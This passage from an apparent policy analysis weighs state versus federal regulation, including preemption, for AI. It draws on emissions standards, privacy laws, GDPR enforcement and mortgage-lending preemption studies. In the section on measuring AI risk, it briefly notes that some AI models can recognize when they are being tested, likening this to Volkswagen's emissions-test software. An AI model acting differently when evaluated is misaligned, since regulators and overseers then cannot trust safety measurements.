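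The greenhouse gas standards of 2010 fit Callander and Harstad's remedy well. California experimented, other states copied it, and the federal government then adopted a common rule close to California's. But one success is weak evidence, and the later cancellations reduce states' incentive to experiment. If a state in the example expects a 50 percent chance that the federal government will cancel the state's policy before it produces any benefit, its expected gain from acting alone falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, which is less than the $4 million cost.

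For AI, the model supports national rules that come after state experiments and borrow from them, as recent federal bills have done. It does not support a moratorium, which would stop the experiments before anyone had learned from them. A permanent uniform rule would also stop them, once Congress had chosen an approach.

### Pollution is easier to measure than AI risk

All of this assumes that governments can tell a good experiment from a bad one. Regulators can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a test bench, compare California's limit with the federal one, and monitor the air afterwards. The measurements can mislead. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. But researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the same pollutants on the road.

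Even with such measurements, people disagree about results. Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights and against much environmental regulation, reviewed studies of state water rules and found no consistent link between stricter rules and cleaner water. Barnes's finding on health violations suggests the opposite, at least for federal rollbacks.

Regulators have no measure of frontier AI risk comparable to grams of pollutant per mile for cars. Testers can score a model's answers to questions about dangerous viruses, but they cannot reliably convert the score into a probability that someone will cause an epidemic. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, much as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. A state can verify that a developer published a safety framework, but publication does not show how much the framework reduced risk.

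Waiting for accidents would not settle the matter either, because a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether a state's rule worked. Suppose a severe accident has a 1 percent chance each year, and a good state rule would cut that to 0.5 percent. The chance of going ten years without an accident would be about 95 percent with the rule and 90 percent without it.

State rules on frontier AI may also lack a comparison group. Researchers can compare states that adopted California's car standards with states that did not, but AI developers usually follow one safety framework everywhere, so Texas cannot serve as a comparison for California. Researchers will therefore be able to measure compliance costs much sooner than safety benefits, and legislators who judge the rules only by early data will tend to undervalue them.

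## Evidence from privacy law on what differing rules cost

The best-known estimate of what it costs companies to comply with many different state rules comes from privacy law, as do several careful studies of the rules' effects.

Compliance costs depend on how strict privacy laws are and how much they differ between states. Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 on a system that deletes customers' data on request, and $15,000 on lawyers who check how each state words that duty. The retailer would still pay the $100,000 under a federal law that demanded the same thing everywhere. A uniform rule would remove only the $15,000, so only that part of the cost is an argument for uniformity. A federal law with no duty to delete would save the whole $115,000, but most of that saving would come from weaker protection.

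### A floor for health records, ceilings for credit reports

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to a federal privacy rule for health records, which most hospitals and insurers had to follow from April 2003. The rule is a minimum standard because the statute leaves in force any state privacy law that is "more stringent".

The federal rule defines "more stringent," which makes it easier to rank two differing laws. A state law is more stringent if, for example, it restricts a disclosure that HIPAA permits or gives patients more access to their own records. HIPAA lets a hospital send a patient's file to another hospital for treatment without the patient's permission. If a state requires permission, its law is stricter and its hospitals must get it. Congress could define "more stringent" in an AI statute too, but the definition would be harder to write.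 HIPAA's tests all depend on whether the patient gets more privacy or control, and a duty to report accidents to a regulator has no single beneficiary comparable to the patient.

Federal credit reporting law mostly sets minimum standards that states may exceed, but it limits state rules on certain subjects. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally overrode only state laws that were inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress barred new state rules on specific subjects, including how long bad debts stay on a credit report and how quickly a credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry, but exempted some existing state laws by name.

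The 1996 ceilings were set to expire in January 2004, which would have freed states to pass stricter laws. In December 2003 Congress made the ceilings permanent and added new ones, several of them on identity theft. The same statute gave consumers a free credit report every year. Credit reporting therefore fits both predictions about the sunset clause in the June 2026 AI draft. The industry had to accept new duties to get the ceilings renewed, and the renewal had no end date.

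Disputes continue about what the ceilings cover, even though the law lists the subjects. When Maine restricted the reporting of medical debt in 2019, credit bureaus argued that federal law preempted the restriction. A federal appeals court rejected their broadest argument in 2022. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sided with the states that year, then reversed its position in October 2025.

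Congress has set neither a floor nor a ceiling for most other personal data. States have filled the gap with data breach laws and, since 2018, general privacy laws.

### Hospitals and state consent rules

Only 41 percent of American hospitals had a basic electronic records system in 2005. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2009) asked whether state privacy laws were part of the reason. By 2002, about half the states had a law that limited when hospitals could disclose patient information without the patient's permission. Miller and Tucker compared the decisions of 2,910 hospitals in states with and without such laws.

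Miller and Tucker estimated that state privacy laws reduced adoption of electronic records by 24 percent. Because states that pass these laws also tend to be richer and more populous, a simple comparison between states could mislead. They instead isolated the variation in laws that reflected residents' taste for privacy, using sign-ups to the national "Do Not Call" list and opposition to national identity cards.

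The likely cause is that records systems are worth more when neighboring hospitals can exchange files. One hospital's adoption made a neighbor about 7 percent more likely to adopt in states without a hospital privacy law, but made almost no difference in states with one. The laws also had no significant effect on hospital software that does not depend on exchanging data, which supports this explanation. However, patients who dislike data sharing might make hospitals cautious even without a law, in which case the law's estimated effect would include some of that caution.

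The 24 percent figure reflects the strictness of state privacy laws rather than the differences between them. A hospital generally follows the law of its own state, and the study recorded only whether a state had a law, not how those laws differed. If Congress had imposed the same consent requirement on every hospital, the rules would have been uniform, but adoption would presumably have slowed in the other half of the country too.

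A later study found that the content of a privacy law can reverse its effect. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, looked at health information exchanges, which let otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. Some states subsidized these exchanges, some required patients' consent, and some did both. As Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, reports, the researchers followed local health care markets every six months from 2004 to 2009:

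| State law | Effect on health information exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives with a consent requirement | 11 percent net increase in the propensity to have a working exchange |
| Incentives without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer exchanges |

Exchanges in states with both kinds of law also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns, so consent rules may have made patients and doctors more willing to take part. States that passed both may also have been more committed to the exchanges from the start, which would make the combination look more effective than it was.

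HealthBlawg's *Health information exchange meaningful consent* (2014) describes some states that required patients to opt in to health information exchanges, some that let them opt out, and at least one that let patients opt out of having their data entered but required them to opt in before a doctor could see it. Such differences in consent rules can make it harder to share a patient's file across state borders, though neither study measured this effect. The differences also made the research possible, because if Congress had chosen subsidies without consent rules for the whole country in 2004, nobody could have compared that policy with the combination of subsidies and consent rules, which worked better.

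### Breach notices in 54 versions

In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to pass one. The District of Columbia and three territories also have such laws, bringing the total to 54. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as in effect a nationwide mandate "with variations that complicate compliance". This mandate developed without a general federal breach law.

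The benefits of breach notification laws are uncertain. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009 to compare each state before and after its law took effect, allowing for national trends and for differences such as income and unemployment. The published article put the average reduction in identity theft caused by breaches at 6.1 percent, and a working version put it at 5.7 percent. According to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an earlier version with data only to 2007 found a reduction of about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled".

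The study could also understate the benefits. A customer's home state determines which breach law applies, so a retailer in Oregon has to notify its Californian customers under California's law. If the retailer improves its security to avoid sending such notices, customers in states without a law are safer too. Identity theft then falls in states with and without a law, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it was when the two groups are compared.

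The burden of differing rules is easier to see in privacy law than in the hospital studies, because one data breach can trigger dozens of laws at once. Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist* reports the IAPP's view that the states' different standards of harm are effectively impossible to reconcile.

That is true if a company wants to send only the notices each state requires. But many of the differences are in how strict the rules are. Some states require notice whenever an unauthorized person has probably obtained the data, and others only when harm is likely. A company can satisfy both by following the first rule everywhere. Deadlines work the same way. Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* (2025) reports that California and New York have joined the states that require notice within 30 days. A company that follows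 the strictest rules everywhere will send some notices that no state requires, and people who get too many may stop reading them.

A company cannot always reconcile the states' rules on the letter's contents in this way. California requires a general description of the breach, while Massachusetts forbids the letter to residents from describing its nature. A company with customers in both states must therefore write two letters. A federal template would remove the need for a second letter without weakening anyone's protection, since nothing suggests that people in either state are safer because the letters differ.

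### The trillion-dollar estimate

The most prominent figure for the cost of differing state laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors preemption. Its press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), compares the cost of 50 state privacy laws over ten years with the cost of a single federal law. But the underlying study, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), does not estimate the cost of a federal law.

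The study works in four steps:

1. It counts how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had passed between 2003 and 2021.
2. It adds a portion of every other state's restrictions, because companies also sell to customers elsewhere. If *R*ₓ is the number of restrictions in state *x* and *d*ⱼ is state *j*'s share of the national consumer goods, finance and advertising industries, the score for state *x* is *R*ₓ + Σ*d*ⱼ*R*ⱼ, summed over all the other states.
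3. It weights the score by how heavily each industry relies on data and compares the result with industry profits. One more restriction goes with profits that are 0.39 percent lower.
4. It applies that percentage to an imagined future in which all 50 states have privacy laws. Three strict states have ten restrictions each, eight have four and the other 39 have two.

By the fifteenth year, companies lose $127 billion a year to their own states' laws and $112 billion to other states' laws. Losses to other states' laws are between $98 billion and $107 billion a year before then, and total more than $1 trillion over ten years.

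The second step is the main problem, because the formula has no term for how similar the laws are. If all 50 states passed the same law and complying with one version satisfied them all, a company in Ohio would have almost nothing extra to do for the other 49, and the figure should be close to zero. The formula would still add a cost for every other state's copy. If only a fifth of another state's duties meant new work, the $112 billion would fall to about $22 billion a year, and the trillion to a little over $200 billion.

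The study also counts the cost of stricter rules as a cost of differing rules. A Texas company that serves Californians under a stricter California law has extra costs, but it would have most of them under an equally strict federal law too. Based on the study's figures, such a federal law would cost very roughly $31 billion a year for each nationwide restriction. This estimate comes from dividing each state's in-state cost by its number of restrictions and adding up the results.

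| Scenario, using ITIF's own coefficients | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 50 state laws, as ITIF models them | $239 billion |
| The same 50 laws, if other states' laws added no cost | $127 billion |
| One federal law with 2 restrictions | $62 billion |
| One federal law with 4 restrictions | $124 billion |
| One federal law with 10 restrictions, as in California | $309 billion |

On these numbers, a single national law as strict as California's would cost more than the patchwork of state laws. A weak federal law would save a lot of money, but mostly by removing restrictions.

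The 0.39 percent figure is also doubtful. The regression adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. California has far more restrictions than most states and differs from them in many other ways, so it would have a large influence on the result. Castro and colleagues check their estimate that California's law costs the state $46 billion a year against a $55 billion estimate in a report for the state's attorney general. But the $55 billion was the initial cost of compliance, which companies pay mainly once, so the comparison does not support their annual estimate.

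Differing rules still cost firms money. According to the study, even small variations in a definition can mean hiring lawyers and engineers, which burdens small firms most. But the study's trillion-dollar figure does not measure that cost, and Congress should give the figure very little weight when deciding on preemption for AI or anything else.

### How alike the state privacy laws are

States did copy one another's privacy laws. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) compares 21 general state privacy laws provision by provision, leaving out Florida's, which applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The 21 laws make 210 pairs of states, and the last column below gives the share of pairs with the same version of a provision.

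| Provision | Most common version | States | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to see, move and delete one's data | Granted | 21 | 100% |
| Right to correct one's data | Granted | 19 | 82% |
| Definition of personal data | Linked to an identifiable person | 19 | 82% |
| Use of sensitive data | Only if the person opts in | 18 | 74% |
| Risk assessments | Before "heightened risk" uses | 17 | 66% |
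| Limits on collection | "Adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" | 17 | 66% |
| Single opt-out signal for all websites | Required | 12 | 49% |
| Chance to fix a violation before a penalty | At the state's discretion | 11 | 48% |

ITIF still wants one federal law, but it finds more significant areas of agreement than of disagreement among the states. Its 2022 estimate assumed that each new law adds its full cost, and this agreement undercuts that assumption.

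The two provisions on which states agree least add little to the cost of complying with differing rules. A company can meet all 21 laws' requirements on opt-out signals by honoring those signals from customers in every state, though it will lose some advertising revenue. The chance to fix a violation matters only after a company has broken the law.

Definitions of "sensitive data" in state privacy laws "vary drastically", according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* (2026). Connecticut's, for instance, includes neural data. A company can apply the longest list everywhere, but it still has to find out what each state's list includes and keep checking for changes.

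Most state privacy laws follow a model that Virginia pioneered, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce treats California and Maryland as the outliers (Crenshaw, 2026). California requires annual cybersecurity audits of some businesses and lets people sue over certain data breaches. These rules are stricter than those in most other states, and companies object mostly to what they require rather than to the fact that they differ.

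The consensus may not last. Connecticut adopted California's tighter limit on data collection in 2026. In June the Massachusetts House voted 146–0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and allow some private lawsuits, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). If other states follow, state laws will become stricter but not necessarily more varied.

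### One text and 27 national enforcers

The European Union has a single privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly in all member states since May 2018 but lets them set some rules themselves. For example, a child can agree to an online service's use of their personal data at 13 in Belgium but only at 16 in Germany.

Countries have differed much more in how they apply the parts of the GDPR that are identical everywhere. Every organization in the EU must report a serious data breach to its national regulator within 72 hours. The law firm DLA Piper counted 40,647 reports in the Netherlands between May 2018 and January 2020, and 1,886 in Italy. Per resident, the Dutch figure is more than 70 times the Italian one. Dutch companies surely did not suffer 70 times as many breaches per resident, but the Netherlands already had a reporting duty before the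 GDPR, and organizations there were used to it.

Fines are just as uneven. By January 2025, European regulators had imposed about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines, by DLA Piper's count, and Ireland accounted for about €3.5 billion of that. Ireland's share is so large because a company operating in several countries deals mainly with the regulator where it has its European headquarters, and Meta, Google and TikTok all have theirs in Dublin.

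Fines under the same law can depend on who applies it, and Ireland's total fines would be much smaller if its regulator had decided alone. Other national regulators can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the regulators settles the dispute. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, which rose to €225 million after the board intervened. In 2023, the Irish regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board required one, which came to €1.2 billion.

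These disputes also took years, and in late 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations.

The GDPR reduced some of the costs of differing rules, since a company can write one privacy policy for the whole EU and adjust it in a few places, but compliance was still expensive. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Nobody may have missed some of those apps, but the decline resulted from the regulation's requirements, and having the same text in every country did not prevent it.

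A uniform American law could avoid uneven enforcement by having a single enforcer. If Congress also lets state attorneys general enforce the law, enforcement would probably vary somewhat, as it does in Europe, unless Congress creates a way to settle disagreements among them.

### Federal privacy bills in 2026

Congress has not passed a general privacy law. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (Captain Compliance, 2026), published by a seller of privacy software, counts 49 federal privacy bills by September. The main Republican proposal is the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, which Representative John Joyce introduced on April 22 after more than a year of work by a committee group (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*).

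The House Republicans' privacy bill largely follows the model used by most states with general privacy laws, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). It would preempt almost all state privacy laws in favor of a single federal one, and members of a House subcommittee split along party lines over it at a hearing on June 3, StateScoop (2026) reported. Supporters called the bill a commonsense extension of the state laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favors companies (Law360, *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*).

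Earlier federal drafts had support from both parties. This bill departs from them significantly, according to Kerry's (2026) Brookings Institution commentary, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. Democrats have backed a national floor that lets states add rules as technology changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the responsible House committee, said this bill "protects corporations and their bottom line". With a Democratic House majority from January, that committee is unlikely to pass a bill with such broad preemption.

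Narrower bills could also preempt state privacy law. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (Butler, 2025) warns about House bills on children's online safety and privacy that would displace any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy laws, and argues that courts could use this wording to strike down state privacy rules for adults too. The risk is plausible because almost every rule on how companies handle data has some connection to children's data.

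The SECURE Data Act would apply to companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, or that handle the data of 100,000 and earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Virginia's law covers companies that handle the data of more than 100,000 Virginians, whatever their revenue. A company with data on 150,000 Virginians that sells none of it would fall under Virginia's law but not the federal one. If the federal preemption clause still overrode Virginia's law for that company, it would have no general privacy duties.

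For a company that already follows the Virginia model, the bill would mainly save the cost of tracking small differences among similar laws. Companies that California regulates more strictly would save more. A company that no longer had to pay for California's annual cybersecurity audit would save money because the requirement was gone, and California could produce the same saving by repealing its rule.

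## Evidence from banking on removing stricter state rules

Congress has never displaced the states' general privacy laws, so nobody can measure what removing them would do. In mortgage lending, a federal agency did remove stricter state rules, on a known date and for only some lenders. Economists have since compared millions of loans to see how those lenders responded.

### State laws against predatory lending

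In 1980 and 1982 Congress overrode state limits on mortgage interest rates, fees and many unusual repayment terms. It added no federal safeguards until 1994, when the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages. Few loans reached the act's thresholds, which were fees of about 8 percent of the loan or an interest rate 8 to 10 points above Treasury rates. By 2005 about a quarter of all mortgages were subprime, meaning costly loans to riskier borrowers. *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2011) reports that the act covered less than 1 percent of refinancing and home improvement loans.

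North Carolina went further in 1999, lowering the fee threshold to 5 percent and banning prepayment penalties on mortgages under $150,000. These charges for paying off a loan early can trap people in an expensive mortgage, because they have to pay the penalty to refinance into a cheaper one. By the end of 2007, thirty states and the District of Columbia had laws on subprime mortgages, which differed in the loans they covered and the practices they banned. A few, including Pennsylvania's and Ohio's, copied the weak federal act mainly to block stricter city ordinances.

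White and colleagues compared 1.2 million loans from states with and without laws that went beyond the federal act. They linked the stronger laws to a 13 percent reduction in prepayment penalties. They also found fewer defaults, though that result varied with which loans they included and how they classified the laws. As with hospital privacy laws, the states that passed these laws may already have differed from the rest, so the 2004 federal exemption is a better test.

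### An exemption for some lenders

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. In August 2003 it declared that Georgia's lending law did not apply to one of them, National City Bank. In January 2004 it adopted a rule, effective February 12, that exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits and have no federal bank supervisor, still had to obey state law.

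| Lender | State with a strong law, before the exemption | The same state, afterwards | State without a strong law |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | State law applies | Exempt | Nothing to be exempt from |
| Independent mortgage company | State law applies | State law applies | No strong state law |

A housing boom was under way in February 2004 and lending standards were falling everywhere, so comparing national banks' loans before and after that date would not isolate the effect of the exemption. Comparing national banks with independent companies in the same state removes changes that affected all local lenders, and comparing states with and without strong laws removes changes that affected national banks across the country. If national banks' loans got worse only in states where the exemption freed them from strong laws, and by more than their competitors' loans did, the exemption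 is the likely cause.

### More defaults on refinancing loans

Ding, Quercia and colleagues made this comparison in *The Preemption Effect* (2010), later published in a journal as *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012). They used about 1.1 million subprime and other nonprime mortgages from 47 states, which lenders had made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

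The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing loans. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower, so the odds in states with strong laws rose by 32 percent relative to other states. The same measure rose by about 10 percent for independent companies, which reflects how the market was changing anyway. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 to remove that change gives 1.20, so the exemption raised the odds of default by about 20 percent. About 12 percent of these loans defaulted on average, so the increase would mean about two more defaults per hundred loans.

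The effect was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing, and national banks did no worse than the market trend on loans to buy a home. Ding and colleagues point out that most state laws restricted refinancing more than purchases, so the exemption changed less for purchase loans. The sample left out any loan that had ended before December 2006, including those that failed fastest.

National banks' loans still defaulted less than independent companies' loans in every category, before and after the exemption, so state law alone did not make independent companies careful. The exemption made national banks' refinancing loans worse than they would otherwise have been, but the foreclosure crisis had other large causes.

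### How risky terms spread to other lenders

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, found that national banks freed from state laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties. In counties where national banks had a large market share, lenders still subject to state law responded by offering risky features that the laws did not restrict, such as deferred amortization, which postpones repayment of the amount borrowed. These lenders attracted borrowers with teaser rates, which start low and later rise.

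An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), gives estimates from nearly 7 million loans. In states with strong laws, the share of national banks' loans with a prepayment penalty rose by about 15 percentage points relative to other lenders' loans. The average share across those states was about 32 percent. The period during which borrowers had to pay the penalty grew by four months, from an average of eight.

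The researchers checked the result by comparing lenders within the same county and month, so a local boom could not explain the difference. They also matched each national bank loan with a similar one from another lender in the same ZIP code and quarter, and found an effect of 18 points. National banks and other lenders had followed similar trends before the exemption. When the researchers added states without strong laws as a further comparison, the effect on prepayment penalties shrank but remained significant.

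That last check matters more for another of the draft's results. In the simpler comparison, the average credit score of national banks' borrowers fell by 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers. With the extra states included, it fell by only about 10 points, so the exemption probably did not cause most of the apparent decline. The evidence on prepayment penalties is stronger, and the published article emphasizes it.

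The draft's evidence that risky terms spread is also fairly convincing. In counties where national banks were strong, other lenders increased the shares of their loans that were interest-only, adjustable-rate and deferred-amortization by 5 to 6 percentage points each. They did not add prepayment penalties, which state law still restricted. The shares mostly did not rise in counties where national banks had little business. These lenders' complex loans in the more competitive counties were also more likely to default.

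Ding and colleagues use independent companies as a comparison group for national banks. If those companies took more risks because national banks did, the estimates would understate the total harm. That could explain why Ding and colleagues found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, since both groups' lending may have worsened together.

An AI preemption law would normally exempt all developers from state rules at once, so no company would gain an exemption that its rivals lacked. But competition could still push a careful developer to drop a precaution that the law no longer required.

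### What borrowers and banks gained

The exemption also increased the supply of credit. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties where national banks were most and least active, in states with strong laws. They estimate that the exemption raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. House prices and employment in businesses that depend on local customers also grew faster.

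Delinquencies fell by about 30 percent during the boom, because households could avoid missing payments by borrowing more. They rose by a similar amount during the recession, when those households had more debt. Someone evaluating the exemption in 2005 would have found more credit, more jobs and fewer missed payments, and could reasonably have called it a success. This is a problem for proposals to test AI preemption with a short sunset, since the benefits of removing a safety rule can appear years before the harm.

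The OCC based its case for the exemption on compliance costs. Georgia's original law, for example, divided home loans into three categories, and other states divided them differently. The agency argued that such differences were especially expensive for small banks operating in several states.

In *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (2004), the OCC economist Gary Whalen tested the argument with share prices from October 2002 to January 2004. His sample included 43 holding companies that mainly owned national banks and 75 that mainly owned state banks. If investors expected an exemption to save a bank money, its shares should have risen more than usual when the OCC announced one.

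Whalen found no strong gain for national banks as a group. Small companies with national banks in several states gained more than larger companies, and more than similar-sized companies in a single state. That pattern supports the argument about differing rules, because freedom to make riskier loans would have helped a bank in one strict state too. The study found little sign that state banks lost out.

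But share prices reflect what investors expected banks to earn, and investors in January 2004 could not have accounted for the losses of 2008. Whalen's result is good evidence that differing state laws cost small multistate banks money. It cannot show whether the savings were worth the later harm to borrowers, or whether an equally strict federal rule would have saved the banks as much.

### What caused the harm

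Opponents of preemption often cite the 2004 exemption as evidence against uniform rules, but the exemption made three changes at once. It gave national banks the same rules in every state, left them with much weaker rules than the strict states had imposed, and put enforcement under a single agency that depended on fees from the banks it supervised.

The loan terms suggest that the weaker rules mattered most. National banks added the prepayment penalties that state laws had restricted. According to the 2015 draft, they became about 5 points less likely to make interest-only loans, which those laws had not prohibited. White and colleagues found that stricter state laws also had larger effects on risky terms than milder laws did. The changes followed the content of the state laws closely, which would be hard to explain if uniformity itself had caused the harm.

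No lender in these studies was subject to a strict national rule on subprime loans, so the studies cannot show how such a rule would have worked. If Congress had applied North Carolina's law to every lender in 2004, national banks would have had uniform rules and still faced most of the restrictions. The studies are therefore strong evidence against replacing strict state rules with a weak federal one, but weak evidence against uniformity. A better test would compare national banks that operated in one strict state with those that operated in many states, because the exemption gave both groups the same freedom from state rules but gave uniformity only to the second.

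The agency's incentives are harder to assess. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (McCoy and Engel, 2012) describes how banks could choose their regulator by changing their charter, and how regulators competed for them. JPMorgan Chase, which had $649 billion in assets, moved from a state to a national charter in 2004. HSBC also switched, and the head of the OCC publicly celebrated such moves. In states with strong laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007.

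In March 2007, Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a rival federal agency that had presented itself as less antagonistic. The bank was already exempt from the state laws under the OCC, so Countrywide was evidently looking for gentler supervision. Countrywide's fees made up about 3 percent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget.

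However, the OCC relied on banks' fees long before 2004, while national banks still had to obey state lending laws, so fee funding alone cannot explain why their loans changed after February 2004. It may explain why the agency removed the state laws and then relied mostly on advisory guidance, which left it free to decide whether to act against a bank. Every national bank got the weaker rules and the same supervisor, so researchers cannot use the loan data to separate the effect of the rules from that of the supervisor. They can use the data to show that removing the state laws without an equally strict replacement made some loans riskier.

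This evidence is most relevant to AI bills that would displace state duties before federal ones take effect, as the July FRONTIER Act would, or replace state duties with voluntary standards. It is less relevant to a uniform rule that is as strict as the state laws it displaces and has a capable enforcer.

### When the state is the weaker regulator

The mortgage studies do not show that states supervise companies better than the federal government does. Di Maggio and colleagues cite research on bank examinations which found that federal supervisors were stricter, downgrading banks about twice as often as state supervisors did.

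A change in the oversight of investment advisers provides a cleaner test because only the regulator changed. In 2012, firms that managed between $25 million and $100 million moved from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators, but the rules stayed the same and the firms still had a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. The firms' conduct had not prompted the move, which Congress made to free the SEC to oversee hedge funds and other private funds.

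Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that left SEC oversight with 4,683 that stayed. From 2009 to 2014, about 1.07 percent of advisers received at least one client complaint in a given year. After the move, the rate at the firms that left rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to those that stayed, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

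Complaints rose most in states where regulators had the smallest staffs, the lowest salaries or the slowest budget growth, and at firms far from the regulator's office. This makes it less likely that complaints rose because state officials were better at encouraging clients to come forward. Firms in New York and Wyoming stayed under the SEC because those states did not examine advisers, and the result held when the researchers used those firms as the comparison group. The size of the effect is less certain, because the SEC may have supervised its remaining firms better once it had fewer of them.

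Like the environmental studies, this one suggests that some states would enforce federal AI duties weakly. Complaints rose most where regulators had the fewest resources, so Congress could address this by giving state offices money and technical help.

### Congress restores a floor

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose mortgage rules apply to all lenders whatever their charter. This gave companies less reason to seek out a lenient supervisor. The Act also made the federal consumer protections a minimum that states could exceed.

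National banks kept a partial exemption from stricter state laws. Under the act's main test, federal law displaces a state consumer finance law that "prevents or significantly interferes" with a national bank's exercise of its powers. Congress rejected field preemption and required the OCC to decide preemption case by case, on substantial evidence.

The Supreme Court considered that test in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). The case concerned a New York law that requires lenders to pay interest on escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for property taxes and insurance. The Court left open whether federal law preempted the New York law and told lower courts to compare the state law with those in its earlier cases and use "common sense". Following that guidance, appeals courts for the First and Ninth Circuits upheld similar state laws, but the Second Circuit ruled against New York's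 on May 5, 2026.

Ten days later the OCC issued two rules. The first states that national banks have the power to decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. The second concludes that federal law preempts New York's law and 13 similar ones (OCC 2026). The first rule helps to create a direct conflict between state and federal law, which the First Circuit had accepted would be enough for preemption. Mondaq's *OCC Preemption Decision and Final Rule Regarding Mortgage Escrow Account State Laws* reports that the agency has begun to issue preemption decisions again after more than a decade of mostly leaving such disputes to the courts. KPMG's *Preemption OCC Final Actions Related to Escrow Accounts and Charges Fees* (2026) also lists an interim rule and order on bank fees.

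Critics told the OCC that it had not examined each state law closely enough and had too little evidence. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) replied that preemption is fundamentally a legal question and that the agency did not have to show that the laws cost banks money. It also mentioned a case study from Iowa, which had repealed a similar law. Before the repeal, lenders had charged higher fees to recover most of the interest the law required them to pay, so borrowers may lose less from preemption than critics fear. The stakes are lower than they were with subprime loans.

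The Oregon Department of Justice announced a lawsuit by ten states on August 11 in *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration's Lawless Handout to Big Banks* (2026). The OCC asked the court in Portland to dismiss or move the case, and the states opposed the request, according to Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* that the wider dispute over bank preemption could return to the Supreme Court.

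Sixteen years after Dodd-Frank, judges still disagree about what "significantly interferes" means. The White House's "undue burden" test for state AI laws would likely lead to the same kind of dispute. A list of preempted subjects would be clearer, but only if Congress also barred agencies from adding to it.

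## What is left to companies, hospitals and other institutions

AI statutes, whether federal or state, leave many decisions to the organizations that build and use AI. Developers write safety frameworks, while hospitals and universities write policies for their staff. Professional bodies add their own rules. The American Bar Association, for example, advised lawyers in 2024 that they remain responsible for work they produce with AI. Standards bodies publish technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage its AI systems.

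Lawmakers also choose between a floor and a uniform rule when they regulate institutions. A law can set a minimum and let institutions go further. HIPAA lets a hospital ask for patients' permission even where the law does not require it. A law can instead prescribe one procedure. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools set out the calculation for comparing how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. A law can also require an institution to write its own rule and follow it, as SB 53 does.

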